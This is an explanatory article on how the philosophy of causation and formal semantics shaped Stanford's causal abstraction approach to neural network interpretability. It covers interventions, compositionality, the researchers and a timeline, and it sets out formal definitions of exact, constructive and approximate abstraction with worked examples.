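# Philosophy of Causation and Formal Semantics as Roots of Stanford's Interpretability Work

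## What are the two traditions, and who brought them together at Stanford?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal description of a system faithfully summarises a more detailed one. Since 2020, a group at Stanford University has used it to explain neural networks, the programs behind present-day artificial intelligence, by testing whether a network has the same causal structure as a short algorithm that a person can read. This work is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. It draws on two older traditions: the philosophical and mathematical study of causation, and formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that uses logic to describe what sentences mean. The philosopher Thomas Icard, the linguist Christopher Potts and their doctoral student Atticus Geiger did the most to bring these traditions together.

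### The puzzle

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. The input is represented as a list of numbers, which layers of small computing units called neurons then process. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. Training on examples adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can follow every calculation.

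In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, the Stanford group described "something of a paradox" about neural networks. We can inspect the exact causal relations among all of a network's parts, but tracing the arithmetic does not answer people's questions about the network, such as whether it handles an unusual kind of input or treats all groups of people fairly.

The group's own example is a network that takes in three numbers and always outputs their sum. It might add the first two and then the third, add the last two and then the first, or compute no partial sum at all. These procedures all produce the same output for every input, so testing from the outside cannot tell them apart, and the inside contains only lists of activations. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a transparent algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of such opaque detail.

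Cognitive scientists face a similar gap when they study minds. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, David Marr's 1982 scheme has three levels of analysis: the computational level (what a system computes and why), the algorithmic level (the representations it uses and the procedure that works on them) and the implementational level (the physical hardware, such as neurons, that carries out the procedure). Geiger and his co-authors place their work at the algorithmic level, between a model's weights and the record of its inputs and outputs.

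### Causal models and interventions

The modern theory of causal models goes back to the 1920s and the American biologist Sewall Wright; economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have all added to it since. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, its mechanism, that fixes its value from the values of other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill as its example, and three of the grill's variables are enough here. *Gas level* runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high). *Igniter* is 1 if someone presses it and 0 if not. *Flame* also runs from 0 to 3, and its mechanism is

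$$\text{Flame} = \text{Gas level} \times \text{Igniter}.$$

With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is 3 × 1 = 3.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its mechanism. The variable's effects then change through their own mechanisms, while its causes stay the same. If someone turns the gas down to 1, the mechanism for the flame still operates, so the flame also drops to 1. If the gas is instead left at 3 and someone forces the flame itself to be low (the encyclopedia's example uses kerosene and a match), Flame = 1 replaces the flame's equation and the gas stays at 3.

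Ordinary algebra has no such asymmetry. Given a flame of 1 and a pressed igniter, the equation yields a gas level of 1. A bystander who saw the low flame would be right to infer that level, but the person who had just poured the kerosene would be wrong to. Unlike a set of equations alone, a causal model distinguishes between seeing a value and setting it, which is why the Stanford method relies on interventions where other methods look for correlations.

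In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, a causal model $\mathcal{M}$ consists of a set of variables $\mathbf{V}$, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism $\mathcal{F}_X$ for each variable $X$, which takes the values of all the variables and returns a value for $X$. Most mechanisms depend on only a few of these values, and the variables that $X$'s mechanism depends on are its parents. An intervention $\mathbf{i}$ on some of the variables produces a new model, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{i}}$, which is identical to $\mathcal{M}$ except that a constant function replaces the mechanism of each of those variables. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, exactly one assignment of values satisfies all the mechanisms, and that assignment is the model's prediction.

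A neural network fits this definition as it stands. The variables are the neurons, and the weights fix the mechanisms. Geiger and his co-authors give a tiny network with two positive inputs, three neurons in the middle and one output:

$$Y_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2),$$

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3).$$

For the inputs 5 and 3, the middle neurons take the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. For 3 and 5, they take the values 0, 2 and 8, and the output is also 5. The network computes the larger of its two inputs. If we intervene by setting $Y_1$ to 0 when the inputs are 5 and 3, the output falls to 4, which is neither input. The equations describe the network completely, but even in this case a reader has to work out what it is for. A large language model has billions of weights, so trying to do this by reading its equations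 is hopeless.

Researchers can read and set every variable in a neural network, exactly and as often as they like. An economist cannot rerun a recession with one price altered, and a neuroscientist can record only a small part of a living brain. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which causal inference does not face its usual obstacle, that some relevant variables are unobserved. But a researcher who suspects that a network stores a partial sum must still guess where, and the number of groups of neurons that might hold it is astronomically large.

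Causal modelling also supplied the idea that a system can have more than one correct model. Whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which variables the modeller includes, because adding an intermediate step turns a direct cause into an indirect one. Two people can therefore describe the same system with different variables and at different levels of detail, so we need a theory of when their descriptions agree. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona worked on this question in 2016, Paul Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern in 2019. The Stanford group applied this theory, which was developed elsewhere, to neural networks.

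### Compositional meaning and inference

Formal semantics studies how the meanings of sentences arise from the meanings of words, and which conclusions a sentence allows a listener to draw. Its central principle, compositionality, is that the meanings of a phrase's parts and the rule that combines them determine the meaning of the phrase. *Compositionality* (Nefdt and Potts, 2024), an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrates this with the sentence "the kitten sleeps quietly". One function takes the meanings of "the" and "kitten" and returns α, the meaning of the noun phrase. Another takes the meanings of "sleeps" and "quietly" and returns β. A final function takes only α and β, not the meanings of the individual words, and returns the meaning of the sentence.

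The idea has precedents in the work of the logician Gottlob Frege, but its modern form comes from Richard Montague, who in 1970 saw "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians". Logical languages are compositional by design, so Montague's view gave reason to expect that English would be too. The principle also helps explain how speakers understand sentences they have never met. Anyone who knows what "the kitten sleeps" means, and knows how puppies relate to kittens, understands "the puppy sleeps".

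Critics of compositionality point to idioms such as "pull strings", which are hard to explain compositionally. Some linguists, called construction grammarians, think such half-fixed patterns are central to language rather than marginal. Wlodek Zadrozny also argued in 1994 that any assignment of meanings can be encoded as a compositional one if the meanings can be abstract enough. If so, the principle alone rules nothing out, and only specific claims about which parts a sentence has and how they combine have substance.

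A distinction that Nefdt drew in 2020 matters more for the study of neural networks than either objection. A system shows *outcome* compositionality if its behaviour looks compositional from outside, which it could achieve by memorising phrases. It shows *process* compositionality if it actually carries out the steps of a compositional analysis. *State* compositionality, a weaker notion in between, requires only that a compositional analysis of the expression be possible. As with the adding network, behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish process from outcome. Nefdt and Potts think that large language models, at least in some instances, acquire process compositionality just from training to imitate text. Testing this requires interventions because it is a claim about internal causes.

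For such tests, the group chose natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The 2021 paper by Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts uses deliberately stilted, artificial sentences in which words like "every", "no" and "not" interact.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| every baker eats no bread | no angry baker eats no bread | contradiction |
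| every silly professor sells not every book | every silly professor sells not every chair | neutral |
| not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea | some baker does not admit no idea | entailment |

The contradiction is the easiest to explain. If every baker eats no bread, then no angry baker eats any, but the second sentence says that each angry baker eats some. (The label assumes that there are angry bakers.) In the neutral pair, facts about books don't determine facts about chairs. The entailment takes more steps. If not every sad baker fails to admit every odd idea, then at least one sad baker admits them all, so some baker admits something.

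Working out these inferences on paper means going phrase by phrase, and each step produces an intermediate result that the next one uses. Such a procedure, written as variables and mechanisms, is a causal model, and this is where the two traditions meet. Semanticists had spent decades writing explicit procedures for getting from words to inferences, and Geiger and colleagues observe that models of this kind, from linguistics and cognitive science, can serve as hypotheses about what a network does.

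### The people

Icard is the Clarence Irving Lewis Professor of Philosophy at Stanford and, by courtesy, Professor of Computer Science, according to his university profile page, *Thomas Icard*. Before Stanford he took the Master of Logic programme in Amsterdam from 2006 to 2008, according to the page *Thomas Icard III* at the ILLC, the city's institute for logic and language. He had worked on both language and causation before he wrote anything about neural networks, so the two traditions don't divide neatly between him and Potts. His publications include "Inclusion and Exclusion in Natural Language", a 2012 paper in a logic journal, and "Normality and actual causal strength", a 2017 paper on how people judge causes.

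Potts received his PhD from the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2003 and taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst before moving to Stanford, according to a UCSC notice (2015). He is now Professor of Linguistics and, like Icard, holds a courtesy appointment in computer science (Potts, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025).

Geiger did all his degrees at Stanford, starting with a BS in Symbolic Systems, which spans computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology, followed by an MS in computer science and a PhD in linguistics. His curriculum vitae shows that he began combining these fields early. In the summer of 2017 he worked on a natural language inference dataset with the linguist Lauri Karttunen and Ignacio Cases, one of Potts's doctoral students. Potts and Icard both advised his 2019 undergraduate honours thesis, *Can Natural Language Inference Models Perform Natural Logic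 Reasoning?* In spring 2020, a few months into his PhD, he gave guest lectures at Stanford to a linguistics class on natural logic and to the philosophy department's logic seminar on causal abstraction and its use in analysing neural networks.

His dissertation, *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models* (2023), was submitted to the Department of Linguistics. The Stanford library's record lists Icard and Potts as supervisors and the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman as the other committee members. Goodman trained as a mathematician and is Professor of Psychology and of Computer Science, according to the department's page, *Noah Goodman*. He joined the research later. His name is not on the group's 2020 and 2021 papers and first appears in 2022.

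### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

The reference list of the Stanford AI Lab post and the publication lists of Potts and Geiger supply most of these dates.

- 2017: Rubenstein and six co-authors publish a definition of when two causal models agree about the effects of interventions.
- 2019: Beckers and Halpern publish "Abstracting causal models". Geiger, Cases, Karttunen and Potts publish a set of hard inference tests for neural networks, and Geiger begins his PhD.
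- 2020: Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Potts report the group's first interventions on the internal states of an inference network.
- 2021: Geiger, Hanson Lu, Icard and Potts bring in the formal theory of causal abstraction. It is the first paper in Geiger's list with both of his advisers on it.
- 2022: The group, now with Goodman, publishes a way to train a network to have a chosen causal structure.
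- 2023: Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu, Potts, Icard and Goodman publish a method that searches for a high-level variable spread across many neurons. In October Geiger starts a non-profit research group of his own with a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and in December he completes the PhD.
- 2024: Wu and colleagues publish pyvene, a software library for interventions on neural networks.
- 2025: The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* publishes the group's long theoretical paper, *Causal Abstraction*, which had circulated since 2023.
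- 2026: Stanford offers CS 221M, Mechanistic Interpretability, for the first time, from 30 March to 3 June. Stanford's profile of Icard includes it among his courses for 2025–26. On the course page at Stanford University his fellow instructors are Geiger, by now at the interpretability company Goodfire, Amir Zur and Jing Huang. More than 200 students apply, and Potts gives a guest lecture on 4 May.

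## When is one causal model an abstraction of another?

A cook who turns down the gas on a grill expects a smaller flame, and so would a chemist who could follow every molecule of the gas. They describe the grill with very different variables, but their descriptions agree because both give matching predictions whatever the cook does. The theory of causal abstraction makes this kind of agreement precise. Its main definitions came from researchers outside Stanford, at a Max Planck institute in Germany, Cambridge, Amsterdam, Utrecht, Cornell and Caltech.

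### Explaining by saying what would change

For much of the twentieth century, the leading philosophical account of explanation was that we explain an event by deriving it from laws of nature and earlier conditions, which shows that it was to be expected. But a falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm without explaining it.

Woodward (1997), a philosopher then at Caltech, argued that an explanation must also answer "what if things had been different" questions. One of his examples is the strength of the electric field around a long, evenly charged wire,

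$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r},$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge on each unit of length, $r$ is the distance from the wire and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. The formula gives the strength of the actual field. It also tells us that twice the charge would double the field and twice the distance would halve it. A rule that predicts storms from barometers has no such use, since someone who pushes the needle down leaves the weather as it was.

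Other researchers were building the mathematics for this idea in the same years. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how to infer causal structure from statistical data and use it to predict the effects of interventions. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced the notation $do(X = x)$ for setting a variable $X$ to the value $x$. An ordinary statistical model with fixed parameters gives one probability distribution over its variables, while a causal model gives one for every intervention. Two causal models can therefore predict the same observations but different effects of interventions, so a faithful summary of a causal model has to preserve the whole family of distributions.

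Philosophers were slow to accept theories that define causes through manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* reports two standard complaints. Critics said that such theories are circular, because to manipulate a variable is already to cause it to change, and that they tie causation too closely to what people can do. Defenders reply that we can know that a push moves a lever without yet knowing what the lever does, and that an intervention need not be anyone's action. The theory of abstraction can leave this dispute open, because it takes two causal models as given and concerns only whether they agree.

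### Merging many small variables into a few large ones

Most causal methods start from a list of variables that somebody has already chosen. Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon and Yumi Iwasaki studied how to shorten such a list, and published "Causality and model abstraction" in 1994. Iwasaki had written a 1990 report on abstraction for Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, but it concerned reasoning about physical devices and came three decades before Icard, Potts and Geiger took up the subject.

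Simon and Albert Ando had earlier proved theorems about systems whose parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. In a building, for example, air mixes quickly inside each room while heat passes slowly through the walls, so after a while one temperature per room describes the building well enough. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, a 1988 conference paper, gives a procedure for constructing a smaller system whose behaviour approximates the long-term behaviour of the full one.

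In a building, the rooms suggest the groups. An image has no such guide, because it has many pixels and few of them mean anything alone. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, all at Caltech, asked in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) how to construct a causal variable from pixels.

Their example involves two hidden coin tosses. If the first coin lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar. If the second does, it contains a horizontal bar. A system looks at the image and either responds or doesn't. The horizontal bar makes a response more likely, and so does heads on the first coin, through a route that bypasses the image. The vertical bar has no effect on the response, but it predicts the response because it appears exactly when the first coin lands heads.

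To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a response is 10%, plus 40 percentage points if there is a horizontal bar, plus 30 if the first coin is heads.

| Bars in the image | Chance of a response when we come across such an image | Chance when we edit the image to look like this |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10% | 25% |
| vertical only | 40% | 25% |
| horizontal only | 50% | 65% |
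| both | 80% | 65% |

Editing an image doesn't change the coin, so the last column averages over heads and tails. Chalupka and colleagues put two images in the same *observational* class if they give the same prediction (the middle column) and in the same *causal* class if editing an image into either would have the same effect (the last column). This example has four observational classes and two causal ones. The visual cause of the response is the variable whose value is the causal class, here whether the image has a horizontal bar.

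In the table, the causal classes are unions of observational ones, and the Caltech group proved that this holds for almost all probability distributions. It can fail by coincidence. If the bar and the coin had each added exactly 40 points, "vertical only" and "horizontal only" would have had the same prediction but different effects. Without such a coincidence, a researcher can sort images with an ordinary classifier and then run one experiment per class instead of one per image.

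Chalupka and colleagues also distinguished causing from constituting, and the later theory relies on this distinction. Pixels constitute the bar rather than cause it, as atoms constitute a table, and nobody can change the bar while leaving every pixel alone. The link between the two levels of description is therefore not causal. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), the same three researchers extended the method to cases where the effect also consists of many small variables, and tested it on simulated recordings of neurons.

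The method finds one large cause and one large effect. A description with several steps, such as an algorithm that stores one result and uses it to compute another, needs a definition that compares whole models.

### Exact transformation

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) supplied a definition of when one causal model is an abstraction of another. Five of the seven authors, including Rubenstein and Weichwald, worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and Rubenstein was also at Cambridge. The other two were at the University of Amsterdam.

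Besides variables and mechanisms, their causal models include a probability distribution over outside influences (factors that affect the variables but have no mechanism in the model) and a list of allowed interventions. In one of their examples, a room has a window and two light bulbs, and we can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch. The allowed interventions are to do nothing, to remove either bulb, or to remove both. These have a natural order, since someone who has removed one bulb can go on to remove the other. One intervention comes before another if the second sets all the same variables to the same values and possibly sets others too.

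Take a low-level model $L$ and a high-level model $H$. Write $P_L^{\,i}$ for the probability distribution over the states of $L$ after an intervention $i$, where a state is a value for every variable, and use $P_H^{\,j}$ in the same way for $H$. The definition uses two maps:

- $\tau$ takes each state of $L$ to a state of $H$.
- $\omega$ takes each allowed intervention on $L$ to an allowed intervention on $H$. It must be *surjective*, meaning that it reaches every allowed intervention on $H$, and *order-preserving*, meaning that if $j$ extends $i$, then $\omega(j)$ extends $\omega(i)$ or equals it.

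The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if

$$\tau\big(P_L^{\,i}\big) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i \text{ on } L.$$

Here $\tau(P_L^{\,i})$ is the distribution we get by drawing states from $P_L^{\,i}$ and applying $\tau$ to each. The equation requires that we get the same distribution whether we intervene in the detailed model, let it respond and then summarise the outcome, or translate the intervention first and let the simple model respond. For a heated gas, we can either change the motion of every molecule and then calculate the temperature and pressure, or reason about temperature and pressure from the start, with the same result.

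Surjectivity guarantees that everything we can do in the high-level model corresponds to something we can do in the detailed one. Requiring the map to preserve order rules out two further problems. Suppose that $X_1$ is always 1, that $X_2$ varies at random, and that the high-level model keeps only their sum. If we set $X_2$ to 0, the sum is 1. If we then set $X_1$ to 0 as well, the sum is 0. In the detailed model, the second action adds to the first. If we translate the actions as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", every distribution matches, but in the high-level model we have to undo the first action before we can perform the second. Rubenstein and colleagues also give a case in which "do nothing" in the detailed model translates into an intervention in the high-level one.

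Total cholesterol fails the test. Spirtes and Scheines had used it in 2004 as an example of a badly chosen variable. Doctors once treated the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease, and researchers put patients on diets that changed it. Some found that a higher total increased heart disease and others that it reduced it. The total is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ten-year rate of heart disease per 1,000 people is

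$$\text{cases} = 50 + 0.5 \times \text{LDL} - \text{HDL}.$$

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual diet | 120 | 50 | 170 | 60 |
| Diet A | 150 | 50 | 200 | 75 |
| Diet B | 120 | 80 | 200 | 30 |

Both diets raise total cholesterol to 200, so both translate into $do(\text{Total} = 200)$ in a model that contains only total cholesterol and heart disease. For the equation to hold, that intervention would have to produce 75 cases for diet A and 30 for diet B. No mechanism can do both, so no exact transformation exists, and the question "what does raising cholesterol to 200 do?" has no answer.

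Whether the total works as a causal variable depends on which interventions we allow. If every available diet changed LDL and left HDL at 50, the total would work, because the rate would always be $0.5 \times \text{Total} - 25$, which gives 60 cases at 170 and 75 at 200. A claim that one model abstracts another therefore applies to a particular set of interventions, and it may fail when the set grows.

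Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that some summaries do work. Suppose that $n$ causes act on $m$ effects by simple addition, and that one unit of any cause adds the same amount $a$ to the effects in total, however it divides that amount among them. Then we can replace the causes by their average and the effects by theirs, and

$$\text{average effect} = \frac{an}{m} \times \text{average cause} + \text{noise}.$$

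The 2017 paper gives the factor as $a/m$, a slip that later authors correct. With three causes, two effects and $a = 2$, the factor is 3. Setting the causes to 3, 0 and 0 gives the same average, 1, as setting each to 1, and in both cases the effects add up to 6 and average 3. If the first cause were more powerful than the others, the two settings would produce different average effects, and the average of the causes would fail for the same reason total cholesterol does.

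The 2017 paper's other positive results cover models that leave out some variables and models that describe only the resting state of a process that changes over time. If $H$ is an exact transformation of $M$, and $M$ is one of $L$, then $H$ is also one of $L$. The paper concludes that an exact transformation entitles us to treat the high-level variables as causes in their own right, so "raising the temperature increases the pressure" is more than shorthand for a claim about molecules. Philosophers have since asked whether a relation of this kind could also define what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation.

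### How an exact transformation can mislead

Sander Beckers, of Utrecht University's philosophy department, and Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, thought this definition let in far too much. They raised two objections in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018, published in conference proceedings in 2019).

They object to the use of probability because a convenient distribution can hide real differences between models. Suppose we have any two models, say the gas grill and a model of an election, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. Suppose also that the outside influences in each model take one particular combination of values with probability 1, so that the grill always ends in one state and the election always has one result. If $\tau$ maps every state of the grill to that election result, both routes end at the same result with certainty, so the election is an exact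 transformation of the grill. The same construction makes the grill an exact transformation of the election. This is possible because the definition doesn't constrain what a high-level model does in circumstances that have probability zero.

Beckers and Halpern also object that the modeller may choose the map on interventions separately from the map on states. A simplified version of their counterexample has two lamps in each of two houses. In the first house, the second lamp copies the first. In the second house, each lamp has its own switch and neither affects the other. Suppose that in the first house we may only set the first lamp, and that in the second house we may only set both lamps together, to the same value. Let $\tau$ leave every state as it is, and let $\omega$ translate "set the first lamp to on" into "set both lamps to on". After any allowed intervention, the lamps in both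 houses are both on or both off. The models are exact transformations of each other under every probability distribution, although only one contains a causal link between the lamps.

The lamp example shows that the relation is too weak to count as abstraction. If $H$ is a simpler description of $L$, and the two differ, then $L$ shouldn't also be a simpler description of $H$. The example doesn't show that the equation is wrong, because, as Beckers and Halpern say, the two models do work the same way for those particular interventions.

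### The ladder from uniform transformation to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern respond with a series of definitions, each stricter than the one before. They begin by removing the freedom to choose a distribution. The high-level model is a *uniform transformation* of the low-level model if, for every distribution over the low-level outside influences, there is a high-level distribution that makes it an exact transformation. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition with no probabilities in it. Write $L(u, i)$ for the state that $L$ reaches when the outside influences have the values $u$ and we perform the intervention $i$. There must then be a map $\tau_U$ from low-level to high-level outside influences such that

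$$\tau\big(L(u, i)\big) = H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega(i)\big)$$

for every $u$ and every allowed $i$. The two routes now have to meet case by case, and the grill and the election no longer pass. The lamps still do.

The next definition, *abstraction*, handles the lamp example by having $\tau$ determine $\omega$. To translate a low-level intervention, we take all the low-level states in which the variables have the values it sets and apply $\tau$ to each. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which some set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ has the values $\mathbf{y}$, the intervention translates into "set $\mathbf{Y}$ to $\mathbf{y}$". Otherwise, it has no translation. In the lamp example, $\tau$ changes nothing, so "set the first lamp to on" can only translate into itself, which isn't an allowed intervention in the second house.

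Abstraction also requires that $\tau$ map at least one low-level state to each high-level state. Without this condition, the high-level model could contain an extra variable with no counterpart in the low-level model, and so could be more detailed than the model it is supposed to simplify.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate these ideas with an election in which 99 people vote for or against a proposition. The campaign can air either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, one for each vote and one for the total. The high-level model keeps the advertisements but sorts the voters into three groups of 33 (older wealthy voters, "soccer moms" and young singles) and records only the number of votes in favour from each group. It also replaces the total with a variable for which side won. The 99 people can vote in $2^{99}$ ways, about $6 \times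 10^{29}$, but there are only $34^3 = 39{,}304$ combinations of group counts.

The outside influences determine how each person would vote under each combination of advertisements. Suppose that if only the first advertisement airs, 20 people in the first group, 10 in the second and 25 in the third vote in favour. Running the detailed model gives 99 individual votes, and counting them by group shows that the proposition wins with 55. Starting from the group-level responses gives the same totals and the same win directly.

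An intervention that makes the third voter vote in favour doesn't translate, because in the states that agree with it, the first group's count can be anything from 1 to 33, which is neither a single value nor the full range from 0 to 33. An intervention that fixes all 33 votes in the group, with 20 in favour, translates into "set the first group's count to 20", whichever 20 voters they are.

If the seventh voter were a celebrity whom people in the second group copied, setting the first group's count to 1 would have different effects depending on whether the vote in favour was the celebrity's or a neighbour's. Intervening on the count would then be ambiguous, as it is for total cholesterol. Merging variables makes sense only if, in Beckers and Halpern's phrase, they "work the same way" under the interventions in question.

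Abstraction still lets the modeller choose which interventions to allow, but *strong abstraction* does not. It requires every possible intervention on the high-level model to be the translation of some low-level one. It also requires that, for every low-level intervention that has a translation, applying it and then translating the outcome gives the same result as applying its translation to the high-level model. Each requirement rules out some sensible summaries.

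One example is a description of a falling object by its energy. The low-level variables are velocity $v$, height $h$ and mass $m$, and $\tau$ computes the kinetic energy, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and the potential energy, $9.81\,mh$. Suppose we intervene only on the mass, setting it to 2 kilograms. Since $v$ and $h$ could have any values, any pair of energies remains possible, so the intervention translates into doing nothing. But if the mass was 1 kilogram before, the intervention doubles both energies. The energy description is an abstraction only if we rule out interventions on mass alone, for example by allowing only those that set all three variables together.

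The other case is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels. Let one high-level variable count the black pixels in the upper half and another count those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. We therefore can't set the first count to 5,000 and leave the second free to take any value. We can only set the counts together, so this is an abstraction but not a strong one.

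The top rung of the ladder, *constructive abstraction*, excludes overlaps by definition. It is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables. Formally, we divide the low-level variables into groups $\mathbf{Z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{Z}_n$, one for each high-level variable, and a possibly empty remainder that the high-level model ignores. The map on states then splits into one small map per group:

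$$\tau(\mathbf{v}) = \big(\tau_1(\mathbf{z}_1), \dots, \tau_n(\mathbf{z}_n)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{z}_k$ contains the values of the variables in $\mathbf{Z}_k$. The election meets this condition once we allow interventions on whole groups of votes. The energy example doesn't, because mass counts towards both energies. Separate groups are necessary but not sufficient. LDL and HDL form a perfectly separate group for total cholesterol, and the two routes still fail to meet.

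Beckers and Halpern suspected that constructive abstraction would be the kind that arises most often in practice, and all three of the positive examples from the 2017 paper are constructive. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also describes it as the most common type, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as "perhaps the paradigmatic" one, of particular use for AI models. It suits the study of neural networks because each variable of an algorithm gets its own set of neurons, and intervening on the variable means setting those neurons. The Stanford group later had to relax the requirement of separate sets, because the sets can overlap in real networks.

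Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps given "a few minor technical conditions", which they didn't specify. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive, so the conjecture is false without extra conditions. The examples don't show whether it holds with minor conditions added.

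In his review *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro (2022) interprets the ladder as a way of excluding incompatible models whose distributions have been artificially matched. He points out that these definitions work on outcomes and leave the graph of causes and effects implicit. Other researchers start from the graph, first stating which low-level variable belongs to which high-level variable and then relating the values. Constructive abstraction comes close to this approach, since its groups assign low-level variables to high-level ones.

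### A reply from causal spaces

In *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), Simon Buchholz, Junhyung Park and Bernhard Schölkopf, all at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argue that the objection about probability relies on a peculiarity of models built from equations, so it does not apply in their own framework. Schölkopf was also an author of the 2017 definition.

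In such a model, a single distribution over outside influences determines both what we observe and what happens after an intervention, so rigging that distribution rigs both. A *causal space* specifies the two separately. It consists of a probability distribution over the variables and, for every group of variables, a rule that gives the distribution of everything else once we set that group to particular values. A transformation between causal spaces has to match both the observed distributions and these rules, and it has to match the rules at every low-level state, including states that never occur without intervention. Rigging the observed distribution therefore doesn't help. The objection about the map on interventions doesn't apply either, because a single map assigns low-level variables to high-level ones and determines how interventions translate, and all interventions count.

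Buchholz and colleagues work through an example with two causes and two effects:

$$Y_1 = 3X_1 + X_2 + U_1, \qquad Y_2 = X_2 + U_2.$$

The causes and the noise terms $U_1$ and $U_2$ are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The high-level variables are $X = X_1 + X_2$ and $Y = Y_1 + 2Y_2$. Substituting gives

$$Y = 3X_1 + X_2 + 2X_2 + U_1 + 2U_2 = 3X + (U_1 + 2U_2),$$

so only the sum of the causes matters. We can set them to 1 and 0 or to 0 and 1, and $Y$ averages 3 either way. The weight of 2 on $Y_2$ makes this work. With a weight of 1, $Y$ would be $3X_1 + 2X_2$ plus noise, and the two settings would have different effects.

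The reply succeeds within its own framework, but it concedes the original point about models built from equations, where a rigged distribution can hide differences. The repair also resembles Beckers and Halpern's own. Both test the two routes case by case, and both use the correspondence between the levels to determine how interventions are translated. Buchholz and colleagues say that their condition is hard to satisfy and that even the small example above relies on the bell-shaped distributions. They prove that at most one high-level causal structure fits if the map on states is deterministic and reaches every high-level state, but they note that, for transformations in general, nothing constrains the high-level rules at states outside the range of the high-level distribution.

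### When the match is only approximate

Scientific summaries are rarely exact. The ideal gas law, for example, is extremely useful even though real gases depart from it a little. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extended the theory to inexact summaries. Eberhardt, one of the Caltech researchers behind the work on images, joined Beckers and Halpern for this paper.

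Their main example comes from an earlier study of the tropical Pacific by the Caltech group. The low-level variables were wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a map. The researchers looked for a high-level cause $C$ that summarised the wind and a high-level effect $E$ that summarised the temperatures. One value of $E$ matched what climate scientists call El Niño, a spell of unusually warm water. But the high-level model only approximated the low-level one.

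To measure the gap, Beckers and colleagues start with a distance $d_H$ between high-level states. They follow both routes from the same low-level intervention, measure how far apart the routes end, and take the worst case:

$$d_\tau(L, H) = \min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{i,\,u}\ d_H\Big(\tau\big(L(u, i)\big),\ H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\omega_\tau$ is the translation of interventions that follows from $\tau$. The maximum runs over all allowed interventions and all values of the outside influences. The minimum lets us use the most favourable way of matching up the outside influences. If $d_\tau(L, H)$ is at most $\alpha$, then $H$ is an approximate abstraction of $L$ with error $\alpha$, and the abstraction is exact when the error is 0.

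Total cholesterol failed before, but now it gets a score. Suppose that diets A and B are the only allowed interventions and that we measure distance in cases of heart disease per 1,000 people. The high-level model has to give one answer for a total of 200, but the true answers for the two diets are 75 and 30. Its best choice is the midpoint, 52.5, and the resulting error of 22.5 measures how poor the model is.

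The score depends on the distance we choose. A researcher who cares about height but not gender can give errors about gender no weight, and a colleague with the opposite interests will rate the same model differently. Beckers and colleagues let the choice of distance depend on the application.

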